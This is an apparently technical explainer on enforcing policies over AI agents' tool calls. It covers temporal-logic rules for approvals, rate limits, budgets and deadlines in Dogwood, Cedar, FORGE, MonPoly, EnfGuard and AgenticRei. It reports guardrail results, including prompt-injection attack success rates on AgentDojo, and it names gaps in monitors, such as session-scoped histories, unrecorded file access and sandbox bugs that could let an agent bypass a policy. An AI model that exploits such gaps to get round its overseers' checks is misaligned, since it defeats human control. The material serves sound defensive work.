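Agent-C beat the other guardrails in most comparisons. In one exception, agents using Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec completed 38.7% of the airline tasks, slightly more than with Agent-C, but only 79.3% of their runs stayed within the rules. With the same model, Agent-C raised the average task time by 44%, from 333 seconds without any guardrail to 480 seconds. Where the model allows it, going back to the start of the call takes less computation and works better than sending the prompt again. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, it cut generated text by up to 54% and raised completion on the retail tasks from 36.5% to 42.1%.

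### Order among several agents

A trace is a single sequence of events, but a team of agents works in parallel. Suppose two of the firm's agents are handling Northgate's invoice, and a manager approves $9,000 at the first agent's request. If the second agent then asks to pay, the approval formula is satisfied, because a shared log contains a matching approval from an earlier step. But the second agent may not know about the approval, and the first may be about to pay the same invoice.

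*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) represents events as a graph instead of a single sequence. Its system, FORGE, records each message, tool call and tool result as a point, and draws an arrow from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. Everything in the conversation history that a model receives counts as a possible influence on what it writes next. Events in separate agents remain unconnected until one agent's output reaches the other.

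Policy authors write rules over this graph in Datalog, Rego's ancestor. With suitable names for the events, the approval rule takes two lines:

```
Approved(a) :- Payment(a, payee, amount), DependsOn(a, e), Approval(e, payee, amount).
Deny(a)     :- Payment(a, payee, amount), not Approved(a).
```

The sign ":-" means "is true if", and a comma means "and". Repeating the names "payee" and "amount" means the values must match. DependsOn here includes indirect influence. FORGE would deny the second agent's payment unless the first agent had passed the approval on.

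Datalog rules can also refer to themselves. For example, a rule can state that an event is tainted if it comes from an untrusted source or depends on another tainted event. The engine then follows the taint through any number of messages and agents, which a rule with a fixed number of steps could not do. Evaluation always finishes because the set of recorded events is finite. The graph can overstate dependence, since a model may ignore much of what it reads, so FORGE may block harmless calls.

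The test closest to the approval rule used MALADE, a system in which several agents investigate links between drugs and health problems. An agent had to register for approval before reading drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration, and approval did not carry over between sessions. In 15 trials with GPT-4.1, agents given only instructions read labels without approval 40 times. With FORGE they never did, and all 15 answers were correct both with and without it. FORGE increased the average trial's time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and its cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents, mainly because agents first tried to read labels without approval, were refused, and then registered.

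Palumbo and colleagues also ran customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All agents had the written rules in their prompts. Adding FORGE raised average task success from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, though Gemini's success on airline tasks fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. Each FORGE decision typically took less than a millisecond, much less time than the model took to respond.

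Stricter rules reduce task completion far more. The tests used GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions meant to redirect the agent, and repeated the user's request after every batch of tool results. With that defence alone, 14.1% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. Adding FORGE rules that traced each action back to the user's request cut successful attacks to 0.9%, but completion fell to 62.5%. A second set of rules, which prohibited important actions once untrusted text had entered the agent's context, cut successful attacks to 0.6% and completion to 33.2%. Both sets used the same engine and language, so the difference between them comes from the rules.

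### What order alone leaves out

"Previously" sets no time limit, so an approval from January permits a payment in June if the trace goes back far enough. Counting steps doesn't limit the time either, because three steps may take a second or two days. VIGIL's bounded response counts events, and Elkoussy and Perez list timing and resource use among the requirements their set of constraints does not cover.

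The approval formula also ignores how often an agent pays. After one approval of $9,000 for Northgate, ten payments of $9,000 to Northgate would all satisfy it. The operator "since" can limit each approval to one payment:

```
always ( pay(p, a) → ( no pay(p, a) ) since approve(p, a) )
```

The formula now blocks the second payment because the first one came after the approval. But if Northgate sends two separate invoices for $9,000 and the manager approves both before the agent pays either, the formula allows only the first payment. It blocks the second because a matching payment has occurred since the later approval. To allow one payment per approval, a rule has to count approvals and payments and compare the totals.

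Amounts raise the same difficulty. The approval rule checks only that an amount is identical in two places. If a manager approves two payments of $30,000 on the same day, each one satisfies the rule, but together they exceed the team's $50,000 limit.

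## How can a rule set time windows, counts and running totals?

A rule can use time in three ways. It can refer to the time of day, as in "no payments at night". It can depend on the age of an earlier event, as in rule 2 of the payments firm, where an approval lapses after one hour. It can also limit a quantity over a moving window, and rule 2 does this too by allowing each agent at most three payments in any five minutes. A stateless rule can handle only the time of day by itself.

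### The hour on the clock

Clock conditions have a long history in access control. In temporal role-based access control, developed around 2000, an administrator gives a role a schedule. A hospital might enable the role of night doctor every evening and disable it every morning. The schedule depends on the date and time, not on what the doctor did earlier in the shift.

Cedar has a datetime type for conditions like this, and AgentCore supplies the current time. If the payments firm wanted its agents to pay only between 8:00 and 18:00, it could write:

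```
permit (principal, action == Action::"make_payment", resource)
when { context.system.now.toTime() >= duration("8h")
    && context.system.now.toTime() < duration("18h") };
```

Cedar's `toTime()` function returns the time elapsed since midnight. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* has a similar rule for refunds, with its hours in UTC. A firm in New York would have to convert its office hours to UTC and edit the rule whenever the clocks change. Cedar's date functions also cannot compute the day of the week and include no holiday calendar, so a bank cannot use them to ban wire transfers on weekends and public holidays.

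AWS calls these "time-based" conditions and keeps the word "temporal" for conditions on what an agent has already done.

### Metric first-order temporal logic

The operators "previously" and "since" put events in order but do not measure the time between them. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) attaches an interval to each operator. "Metric" refers to these intervals, and "first-order" to variables such as the payee and the amount. Two of its operators look back:

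| Operator | True at the present step if |
|---|---|
| once[0, 1h] A | A is true at some step no more than an hour old |
| A since[0, 1h] B | B is true at some step no more than an hour old, and A is true at every step after it, up to and including the present one |

"Once" works like "previously" with a time limit, except that an interval starting at zero also includes the present step. The approval rule with its one-hour limit becomes:

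```
for every payee p and amount a:
always ( pay(p, a) → once[0, 1h] approve(p, a) )
```

The interval also limits how much history a program must keep. With this formula, the program can discard each approval after an hour, but with "previously" it would have to keep every approval indefinitely.

Counts and totals need one more addition, called aggregation, which works like the sums and groupings in a database query. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, describe a program that checks logs against MFOTL formulas with aggregation. Their example is a fraud rule: no user may withdraw more than $10,000 in any 30 days. In simplified notation, MonPoly looks for violations like this:

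```
s = SUM of a, for each user u, over every match of
      once[0, 30 days] ( withdraw(u, a) and tp(i) )
violation if s > 10000
```

They run it on a short log:

| Day | Withdrawals |
|---|---|
| 10 | Alice $6,000 |
| 20 | Bob $300, Dan $300, Charlie $2,000 |
| 30 | Alice $6,000 |
| 60 | Charlie $9,000 |

MonPoly reports one violation, by Alice on day 30, with a total of $12,000. Charlie withdrew $11,000 altogether, but the two withdrawals are 40 days apart, so no 30-day window contains both.

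The term tp(i), short for "time point", holds the position of each event in the log. It is needed because MFOTL works with sets, which do not contain duplicates. Without it, Alice's two withdrawals would both produce the pair (Alice, 6000), the set would contain that pair only once, and the total would be $6,000. Dogwood's counts and sums use the same term.

MonPoly can monitor events as they arrive or check a log afterwards. Researchers working with Google used it on logs of more than 26 billion events from a two-year period, which they split into slices and checked separately. One weakness is that the memory MonPoly needs is, in the worst case, polynomial in the length of the log so far. Unlike a log checker, a policy engine must also answer before the withdrawal goes through.

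### Dogwood and its events

Dogwood, which AWS released in August 2026, applies this logic to agents' tool calls. According to InfoQ, its operators for past events are shorthand for expressions in a subset of MFOTL. The rest of the language comes from Cedar, and every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. Conditions on past events go in a block that begins with `when temporal` or `unless temporal`.

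Inside that block, a condition describes an event that the engine should look for in the session's history. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines three events for each tool:

| Event | When the engine records it | Data it holds |
|---|---|---|
| request | It authorizes the call | The tool's inputs |
| response | The tool returns successfully | The inputs and outputs |
| error | It denies the call, or the tool fails | The inputs |

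A payment that goes through leaves a request event and a response event in the history. If the engine authorizes a payment but the bank rejects it, and the tool reports the rejection as an error, the history contains a request and an error.

Four constructions cover most timed rules. "Formerly within" and "since within" correspond to "once" and "since", each with an interval. "Count" gives the number of matching events in a window, and "sum" adds up one of their fields.

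### An approval that lapses after an hour

With shortened action names, the payments firm can write the first half of rule 2 as follows:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"make_payment", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"request_approval"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.payee:  context.input.payee,
    input.amount: context.input.amount,
    output.approved: true
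  }
};
```

Here `input.payee` is the payee in the earlier approval and `context.input.payee` is the payee in the current payment. Both the payees and the amounts must match, so this policy also covers rule 1. AWS requires the `eventResource` line in every such condition to tie the past event to the same gateway.

The last line of the condition is easy to forget, but without it a refusal would permit the payment. When a manager refuses, the approval tool has still worked, so the engine records a response event with "approved" set to false. Matching the response also starts the hour when the manager answers, whereas a request event would start it when the agent asks and would not contain the answer.

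The firm also needs an ordinary permit for `request_approval`. Otherwise the engine denies the agent's request for approval, records an error event, and never finds the response that the payment rule requires.

When the agent asks to pay, the engine searches the session's history for a matching event and gives Cedar the result as a context field. This field serves the same purpose as `matching_approval`, which the firm's own software would otherwise have to supply. If the manager approved at 10:00, the field is true for a payment at 10:40 and false for the same payment at 11:05. An auditor can repeat Cedar's part of the decision from the field's value, but needs the event history to check that value. InfoQ reports that this extra step can make evaluation slower as the history grows, and that Cedar's automated analysis tools do not work on temporal conditions.

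### Three payments in any five minutes

The second half of rule 2 counts payments:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"make_payment", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (k: Long).
    (count for (t: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 5m (
        Action::"make_payment"::request{ eventResource: resource }
        && tp(t)))) == k
    && k > 3
};
```

The condition is true if some whole number k equals the count and is greater than three. The count includes the payment that the engine is deciding on, so "k > 3" allows three payments and stops the fourth. Suppose an agent that already has its approvals asks to pay at minutes 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5.5:

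| Minute | Requests in the last five minutes | Count | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Allow |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 2 | Allow |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 3 | Allow |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 4 | 4 | Deny |
| 5.5 | 1, 2, 5.5 | 3 | Allow |

By minute 5.5, the first payment has left the window. The denied attempt at minute 4 is missing from the last row because, according to the AWS documentation, the engine records a request event only for a call it authorizes.

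AWS's guide to writing policies from natural language contradicts this, saying that a refund the engine denied still counts towards a limit on refund requests. If so, the count at minute 5.5 would be four and the engine would deny the payment. An agent that retried every minute would then never pay again, because each denial would add another event to the window. The documentation's version fits rule 2 better, because a payment the engine denied was never made. The firm could check which version is correct by sending these five requests to a test gateway.

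A moving window is stricter than a counter that resets every five minutes. With the counter, an agent could make three payments just before a reset and three just after it, for a total of six within a few seconds. The moving window would stop the fourth payment.

The rule counts payments per session, but the firm's own rule applies per agent. The two rules match only if each agent has its own session and keeps it open.

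### Permits add up, and so do limits

The approval condition is a permit and the payment limit is a forbid. If the firm had written the limit as a second permit, "permit a payment when the count is at most three", an agent could make three payments in five minutes without approval, because the second permit alone would allow them.

AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* makes this mistake in a demonstration involving an agent at an imaginary private bank. A trade needs a market price less than 30 seconds old, the session's trades must total less than $60,000, and a trade of $25,000 or more needs an adviser's approval. The published code writes each requirement as a separate permit for the same trading tool, so with all of them installed, a recent price would be enough to allow a trade of any size.

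Another rule in the demonstration is meant to withdraw the agent's trading rights after 15 minutes without the adviser's involvement. But its code has the form "permit trades unless the adviser interacted within 15 minutes", so it permits trades only when the adviser has not interacted in that time. Changing "permit" to "forbid" and adding an ordinary rule that permits trades would fix this.

The natural-language guide follows a safer convention, in which a requirement that grants an ability becomes a permit and one that limits something becomes a forbid.

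### One payment for each approval

In Dogwood, "since within" can limit each approval to one payment:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"make_payment", resource)
when temporal {
  !Action::"make_payment"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.payee:  context.input.payee,
    input.amount: context.input.amount }
  since within 1h
  Action::"request_approval"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
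    input.payee:  context.input.payee,
    input.amount: context.input.amount,
    output.approved: true }
};
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The condition holds if a manager approved this payee and amount within the last hour and no such payment has succeeded since. This policy has to replace the earlier permit, which would otherwise allow several payments on one approval.

| Time | Event | Decision |
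|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A manager approves $9,000 for Northgate | |
| 10:10 | The agent asks to pay, and the payment succeeds | Allow |
| 10:20 | The agent asks to pay again | Deny |
| 10:30 | A manager approves $9,000 for Northgate again | |
| 10:31 | The agent asks to pay | Allow |

The first part has to match response events because, at 10:10, the history already includes the request that the engine is deciding on. If the condition were "no payment request since the approval", that request would make it false and the agent could never pay. Matching responses avoids this because the request has no response yet.

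Using responses also lets the agent retry a failed payment. If the bank rejects the payment at 10:10 and the tool reports an error, the history contains no response, so the agent can try again with the same approval. However, the policy would also allow a second payment sent while the first was still in progress.

Responses take a moment to enter the history, so the engine may deny a payment requested immediately after the manager approves it. AWS therefore advises waiting until the approval response is recorded before requesting the payment.

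A cool-down, which forces a pause between two uses of a tool, depends on responses for the same reason:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"make_payment", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1m Action::"make_payment"::response{
    eventResource: resource }
};
```

After a successful payment, the agent must wait a minute before making another. If the policy matched payment requests instead of successful payments, the window would include each payment's own request, with an age of zero, and the engine would forbid even the first payment. The limit of three payments avoids this problem because its threshold allows for the current request.

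### Running totals

A budget uses "sum" in place of "count". The following rule keeps one session's payments within $50,000 in any 24 hours:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"make_payment", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (s: Long).
    (sum x for (x: Long), (t: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h (
        Action::"make_payment"::request{
          eventResource: resource, input.amount: x }
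        && tp(t)))) == s
    && s > 50000
};
```

As in MonPoly, the term `tp(t)` keeps two payments of $9,000 from counting as one. If payments in the session already total $37,000, a request for $13,000 passes because it brings the total to exactly the $50,000 limit, but a request for $13,001 does not. AWS's budget example uses `total >= 3000`, which also blocks a transfer that exactly reaches the limit. The unit depends on the tool. If the payment service takes amounts in cents, 50000 means $500.

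The rule sums requests because a payment in progress has no response yet, so several simultaneous payments could otherwise exceed the cap. As a result, failed payments also count toward the cap. If the engine authorizes a $20,000 payment and the bank rejects it, the agent has $20,000 less to spend for the next 24 hours.

The disagreement over whether to count denied calls matters more here than in the payment limit. Suppose an agent misreads an invoice and asks to pay $60,000, and the engine denies the request. If denied requests counted, the total would stay above $50,000 for a full day and the engine would refuse every payment in the session, however small. The documentation's definition excludes denied requests, so the total would not change.

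### What AgentCore's limits exclude

AWS's documentation from August 2026 gives four limits on temporal policies:

| Limit | Value |
|---|---|
| History a rule can consult | One session |
| Longest time window | 24 hours |
| Temporal operators in one policy | 3 |
| Temporal policies in one policy engine | 25 |

AWS deletes events older than 24 hours, so no rule there can enforce a monthly budget or a weekly quota, or match a payment on Monday to an approval on Friday. This limit comes from the service rather than the logic, as MonPoly's 30-day rule shows. The payments firm would have to keep a monthly total in other software, such as the payment service.

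Dogwood also can't express budgets that follow the calendar. "No more than $50,000 per day" often means a total that resets at midnight, but Dogwood always measures its window back from the current request. InfoQ reports that Dogwood's roadmap includes windows tied to the clock, rules about what must eventually happen, and rules for coordinating several agents.

The session limit rules out any cap on a customer, team or company whose activity spans several sessions. AWS's example is a cap of ten transfers per customer per day across all that customer's sessions, which it says cannot be enforced however the rule is worded. Giving everyone the same session ID would not help, because AgentCore combines the ID with the user's identity and keeps a separate history for each user. AWS recommends keeping sessions as narrow as possible because each can handle only one authorization request at a time,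 but a budget works best with one long session that contains all the spending.

When an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy, AWS also ends the engine's active sessions, and new sessions start with no history. If the firm corrected one rule at noon, its agents would have to get their approvals again, and their spending totals would return to zero.

AWS's documentation and its private-bank demonstration differ on what happens to requests without a session ID. According to the documentation, they fail if the engine has a temporal policy. According to the demonstration, AgentCore creates an ID, which would give each such request an empty history. A rule that requires an approval would then still deny the payment, but a payment limit would never take effect because every count would be one.

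The limit of three operators is less serious. An author who wants to require five earlier steps before a payment can write five forbid rules, each with its own "unless" condition, because all forbids apply together. Each rule counts as one of the 25 policies.

A firm may want two different managers to approve a large payment, but the documented "count" counts events, so one manager approving twice would satisfy the rule. InfoQ lists an operator in the open-source language that counts distinct values, though AWS's documentation for AgentCore mentions only "count" and "sum".

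### Dogwood since August 2026

The interpreter that AWS first released with Dogwood was only for testing the language, so AgentCore was the only place to enforce Dogwood rules in production. AWS has since added the Dogwood Local Engine, which the AWS Open Source Blog presents as a way to govern agents' actions over time. The engine is part of Strands Box, an open-source sandbox that confines an agent on the user's own machine. Zorz (2026), in *Strands Box*, describes the sandbox as a developer preview that runs on Macs with Apple chips, with Linux support to follow.

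In Strands Box, the agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic pass through four checkpoints. Each checkpoint queries the local engine and writes to a shared event history. A rule can therefore block web requests after the agent has read a file of customer data, whether through a shell command or a Python script. This partly addresses VIGIL's failure to detect violations inside scripts.

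One AWS demonstration limits an agent to three Slack messages in ten minutes. The fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule, so the agent can tell it has to wait. Another example caps a payment service at $100 a day.

The history still has gaps. If a user gives the agent direct access to a file, the operating system controls that access and the engine does not record it, so reading the file cannot trigger a later ban. Marc Brooker, one of Dogwood's creators, acknowledges that the sandbox depends on a lot of complex code and that a bug in that code could let an agent bypass a policy.

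NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its agent sandbox. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives "a path to temporal policies" as one of the reasons.

In December 2026 AWS opened a preview of Greenlight, a service that drafts rules for agents from a company's documents and deploys them to AgentCore or Strands Box. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that, before accepting a proposed change, teams can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. AWS plans to add support for multi-agent systems.

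## How can a rule impose a duty with a deadline?

Rule 3 of the payments firm requires an agent to enter any payment above $10,000 in the audit ledger within 60 seconds. A policy engine cannot enforce this duty just by refusing requests, because an agent can violate it by doing nothing.

MFOTL also has operators for the future, and with them the rule is:

```
for every payee p and amount a:
always ( pay(p, a) and a > 10000 → eventually[0, 60s] ledger(p, a) )
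```

Suppose an agent pays Northgate $12,000 and then makes a mistake in the ledger:

| Second | Event | State of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent pays Northgate $12,000 | Begins |
| 20 | The agent enters $12,000 for Westbrook | Open, because the payee is wrong |
| 25 | The agent finishes its task and stops | Open |
| 60 | None | Open, but this is the last moment for a correct entry |
| 61 | None | Breached |

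The breach becomes certain only at second 61, when there is no tool call to block. The formula also has the same flaw as the first approval formula. One entry would cover two identical payments made in the same minute, so a real version should also match payment numbers.

### What a monitor can enforce by blocking

Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of rule about traces. A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happen. Any trace that violates it does so at a definite point, and no continuation can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happen, and any unfinished trace can still be continued so that it satisfies the property.

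"Every large payment eventually gets a ledger entry" is a liveness property, because the entry can always come later. Adding the 60-second deadline turns it into a safety property, because an entry after 60 seconds is too late. Software can therefore detect a breach as soon as the deadline passes without an entry.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break a rule. It proves that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The monitor cannot see future steps, and the program might end at any time, so the monitor has to reject a trace that is unacceptable so far, even if a later step would have made it acceptable. It also has to reject a forbidden trace after a finite number of steps. Under any rule the monitor enforces, every forbidden trace must therefore contain a step after which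 no continuation is acceptable, which is the definition of a safety property.

In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may do nothing. The payments firm could similarly refuse all other tool calls after a large payment until the agent makes the ledger entry. This would work on an agent with more to do, but not on one that has finished its task.

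Not every safety property is enforceable, however. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing. If the rule counted program steps instead, the monitor could enforce it by stopping the program before the last permitted step. The deadlines in Agentproof and VIGIL count steps or events, so a blocking monitor could enforce them the same way. This would not help an auditor much, because an agent halted before its deadline has kept the rule even though the ledger still lacks the entry.

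Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, made this exact by separating events that a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. They compare two rules, both of them safety properties:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units.
- A delivery must follow every request within three time units.

A monitor can enforce the login rule because only a login can break it, and the monitor can block logins. The delivery rule is broken by a clock tick. After a request, the monitor has to allow three ticks because the delivery may still arrive, and it cannot block the fourth. Blocking is enough only if every breach happens at an event the monitor can block. It therefore works for the one-minute cool-down between payments, but not for the ledger rule, which a clock tick can break.

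### Monitors that can act

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied such monitors, called "edit automata", in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. An edit automaton can hold back a series of actions while the program runs as if they had succeeded, then carry them out once the whole series complies, much as a database handles a transaction. This lets it enforce some liveness properties, including the rule that a program must eventually perform an audit if it does anything.

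At the payments firm, the monitor would hold the $12,000 payment until the agent wrote the correct ledger entry, then release both. In the timeline above, Northgate would not get its money, but the firm would never have an unrecorded payment.

Pretending is not always possible, though. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and needs the reply. A payment raises the same problem if its ledger entry must include the bank's confirmation number. Overlapping duties are another problem. Ligatti and colleagues describe a program that closes every resource it opens, but always opens the next one before closing the previous one. Some resource is always open, so a monitor waiting for a compliant moment would never release anything. A busy team of payments agents could produce the same pattern, with one large payment always awaiting its entry. The monitor would have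 to treat each payment separately, which changes the order of events.

An edit automaton also acts only when the program attempts a step. The agent in the timeline stops at second 25, so nothing would trigger the monitor at second 60. Later researchers therefore developed proactive enforcement, in which the monitor has a clock and can issue commands at any time. Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt (2024) describe monitors that can prevent and cause actions. Their software works out the required actions from the policy, so whoever writes the policy does not have to specify a remedy for each possible breach. It also determines in advance whether the policy can be enforced.

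Their policy languages cannot match values such as payees and amounts, but MFOTL can. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022) describes an early MFOTL enforcer that could cause actions but did not support rules about the future. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) added proactive enforcement. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025), by the same researchers, presents a faster tool, EnfGuard, which also supports counts and sums and can process 1,000 to 10,000 events per second.

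EnfGuard keeps a queue of duties and their deadlines. With rule 3 it would work as follows:

1. At second 0, it observes the payment and adds "enter $12,000 for Northgate, by second 60" to the queue.
2. At second 20, it compares the Westbrook entry with the queue and finds no match.
3. At second 60, just before the clock moves on, it finds the duty still open and orders the ledger to record the payment.

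If the agent had made the correct entry at second 40, EnfGuard would have removed the duty from the queue and done nothing more. EnfGuard waits until the last moment so that it intervenes only where the rule would otherwise be broken. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) calls a rule "transparently enforceable" if a monitor can ensure compliance while intervening only in such cases.

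No program can determine for every MFOTL formula whether it is enforceable, so EnfGuard accepts only formulas of certain forms. One requirement is that EnfGuard can get the values for the actions it causes from events that have already happened. Rule 3 meets this requirement because the payee and the amount come from the payment.

### Three designs for the ledger rule

The firm could make the ledger entry a precondition of the payment, let a monitor write the entry, or raise an alarm at second 60. The designs differ most when something goes wrong:

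| Problem | Entry before payment | Monitor writes the entry | Alarm at second 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the wrong payee | The engine refuses the payment | The monitor adds a correct entry, but the wrong one remains | A person corrects the ledger late |
| The bank rejects the payment | The ledger lists a payment that never happened | No duty arises | No duty arises |
| The ledger is out of service | The agents can make no large payments | The firm misses the deadline | The firm misses the deadline |

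The precondition needs only a monitor that can block. In Dogwood, it could look like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"make_payment", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 10000 }
unless temporal {
  formerly within 1m Action::"write_ledger"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.payee:  context.input.payee,
    input.amount: context.input.amount }
};
```

This rule differs from the one management wrote, because the entry now records an intention to pay. It suits a ledger that can mark entries as pending. When the bank rejects a payment, somebody has to correct the entry, so the firm has replaced one duty with another that arises less often.

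If the monitor writes the entry, the original rule can stay, but the monitor needs its own access to the ledger. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor may be unable to insert an action because it lacks a secret key. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (Hublet, Basin and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers have to make sure a system reports the right events and can carry out the monitor's changes. EnfGuard's guarantee assumes that an entry appears when the monitor orders it. If the monitor waits until second 60 and the ledger is slow, there is no time to retry. A cautious firm would have the monitor write the entry at second 30 and use the payment number to discard duplicates.

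In the simplest version, the payment service records every large payment at the time it makes the payment, without involving the agent. The firm would then no longer need rule 3 as a rule for agents. This works as long as the entry contains only facts the service has. If auditors also want the reason for the payment, the agent has to supply it.

An alarm is the weakest design because it goes off only after the firm has missed the deadline. But it needs no control over the ledger, and it also works for duties that software can't perform, such as a manager's duty to phone a client.

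### AgenticRei: duties attached to permissions

Dogwood does not yet cover future events. FORGE's language has no built-in notion of time, and Palumbo and colleagues list time-bounded obligations as a possible extension. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, a prototype whose policy language already has obligations. AgenticRei builds on Rei, an older language based on deontic logic, the logic of what is permitted, forbidden and required. Rei's four basic kinds of statement are permissions, prohibitions, obligations, and dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation.

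An author attaches an obligation to a permission with a line called a "provision". In simplified form, rule 3 would be:

```
Ob_Ledger      a deontic:Obligation ;
               deontic:action      WriteLedgerEntry ;
               deontic:obligedTo   Auditor ;
               rdfs:comment        "Enter the payment within 60 seconds." .

Perm_LargePay  a deontic:Permission ;
               deontic:action      MakePayment ;
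               deontic:constraint  IsAbove10000 ;
               deontic:provision   Ob_Ledger .
```

When an agent asks to pay $12,000, AgenticRei intercepts the call and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource. The policy engine finds the permission and returns "permit" with the obligation attached. If the engine fails or takes too long, AgenticRei denies the request. Once the payment is permitted, the ObligationManager registers the obligation with a deadline, and the agent receives the payment result with the text of the obligation added. If the agent has not fulfilled the obligation by the deadline, the ObligationManager calls an escalation function, which could notify a manager.

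This is the alarm design with a reminder at the start. The duty arises regardless of what the model does, but the model still has to act on the reminder. According to Joshi and colleagues, the system guarantees that it issues the obligation but only monitors whether the agent fulfils it. They are working on automating more of the enforcement.

The published examples do not formally express two parts of rule 3, the deadline and the link to a particular payment. One example requires a report to FinCEN, the US financial-crime authority, within 15 days, but the 15 days appear only in a comment, which the logic ignores. The ObligationManager must therefore get the deadline some other way. The obligation also names a kind of action without specifying the payment, so the rule itself would not prevent the Westbrook entry from satisfying the Northgate duty.

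Joshi and colleagues treat what should count as proof that an agent has done its duty as an open question, and they propose signed receipts. The ledger service would issue a receipt for each entry, and AgenticRei would store it with the duty, so that an auditor could list every duty from the past month with its deadline and receipt.

The FinCEN example also shows how a dispensation works. A payments agent may make a high-value payment only with approval from the treasury, and the permission comes with a duty to report. If the recipient belongs to a legally exempt class, a dispensation removes that duty, and a priority statement makes the dispensation override the obligation, but the payment still needs approval. The payments firm could similarly waive the ledger entry for transfers between its own accounts without loosening any other rule. According to the example's description, the duty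 applies to payments above a reporting threshold, but the code contains no such threshold and attaches the duty to every payment the treasury approves.

Joshi and colleagues report preliminary timings in which a decision, including the search for obligations, takes less than 10 milliseconds on a single machine. The query takes less than one millisecond, and most of the rest is communication between programs. They report no experiment on how often agents fulfil their duties after a reminder. The prototype simulates credential checks, and the researchers have yet to connect it to the software organisations use to run agents.

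### Can Cedar and Rego express obligations?

Joshi and colleagues call obligations "structurally inexpressible" in engines that return allow or deny, such as Cedar and Rego. Neither language has built-in support for obligations. According to the paper, an author would have to write a separate rule that checks for an earlier log entry and link the two by hand.

That is too strong for Rego, which can return structured data along with its decision. The following rule returns the duty from rule 3:

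```
duties contains {"action": "write_ledger", "payee": input.payee,
                 "amount": input.amount, "within_seconds": 60} if {
    input.action == "make_payment"
    input.amount > 10000
    not data.exempt[input.payee]
}
```

The last condition acts as a dispensation. Unlike the published AgenticRei examples, this rule states the deadline and the payment as data that a program can use. Other software has to track the duty and raise the alarm, as the separate ObligationManager component does in AgenticRei.

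Cedar is more limited because its decision is only allow or deny. A policy author can attach a label such as `@duty("write_ledger")` to a permit, and Cedar reports which policies determined its decision, so the enforcement point could look up the label. The label doesn't affect Cedar's evaluation, and its text is fixed, so it can't include the payee or the amount.

Returning duties with a decision also predates AgenticRei. XACML, an access-control standard from the early 2000s, lets a policy send obligations to the enforcement point. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this, but object that XACML does not track whether anyone fulfils them. Tracking is the more useful part of their proposal, and an organisation could add it to Rego without changing languages. The Rei language itself adds a standard way to write obligations and dispensations, so that different tools and auditors can recognise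 them.

### Omissions and penalties

Some frameworks leave out duties on purpose. *JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) is a framework for agents that belong to different organisations, such as hospitals that share patient data. An agent has to justify each action with policy statements from the parties concerned, and auditors can check the justification. Doing nothing never needs a justification, so an agent can ignore messages or go offline without breaking a rule. This makes the system robust when some participants are unreliable.

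As a result, JustAct policies cannot express arbitrary obligations to act. Auditors can identify and punish a forbidden action, but they have no action to examine when an agent misses a deadline. Esterhuyse and colleagues could still express some duties as conditions on permission. In their medical case study, for example, an organisation must obtain consent before it may process a patient's data. Requiring the ledger entry before the payment works the same way.

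They are working on a version with obligations and want to avoid punishing agents for duties the agents could not have known about. AgenticRei's reminder partly addresses this concern, but an agent that stops as soon as the payment succeeds may never process it.

An organisation that can't force an agent to act can penalise it for not acting. In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) let policy authors assign penalty points to each rule. Their agents are logic programs that search for the best plan, not language models. A plan gets points when it includes a forbidden action or omits a required one, and the agent compares plans by total penalty and total time.

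In one test, a simulated self-driving car had to cross a small town. In normal mode, where penalties matter more than time, it chose a route that took 67 time units and broke no rules. In emergency mode, where time matters more, it sped down a street marked "Do not enter" and arrived after 30 time units with 15 penalty points. To protect people, Tummala and Inclezan made some rules absolute, including the duty to stop for pedestrians, and the car obeyed these even in emergency mode. After improvements to the program, finding a plan took about 3 to 6 seconds.

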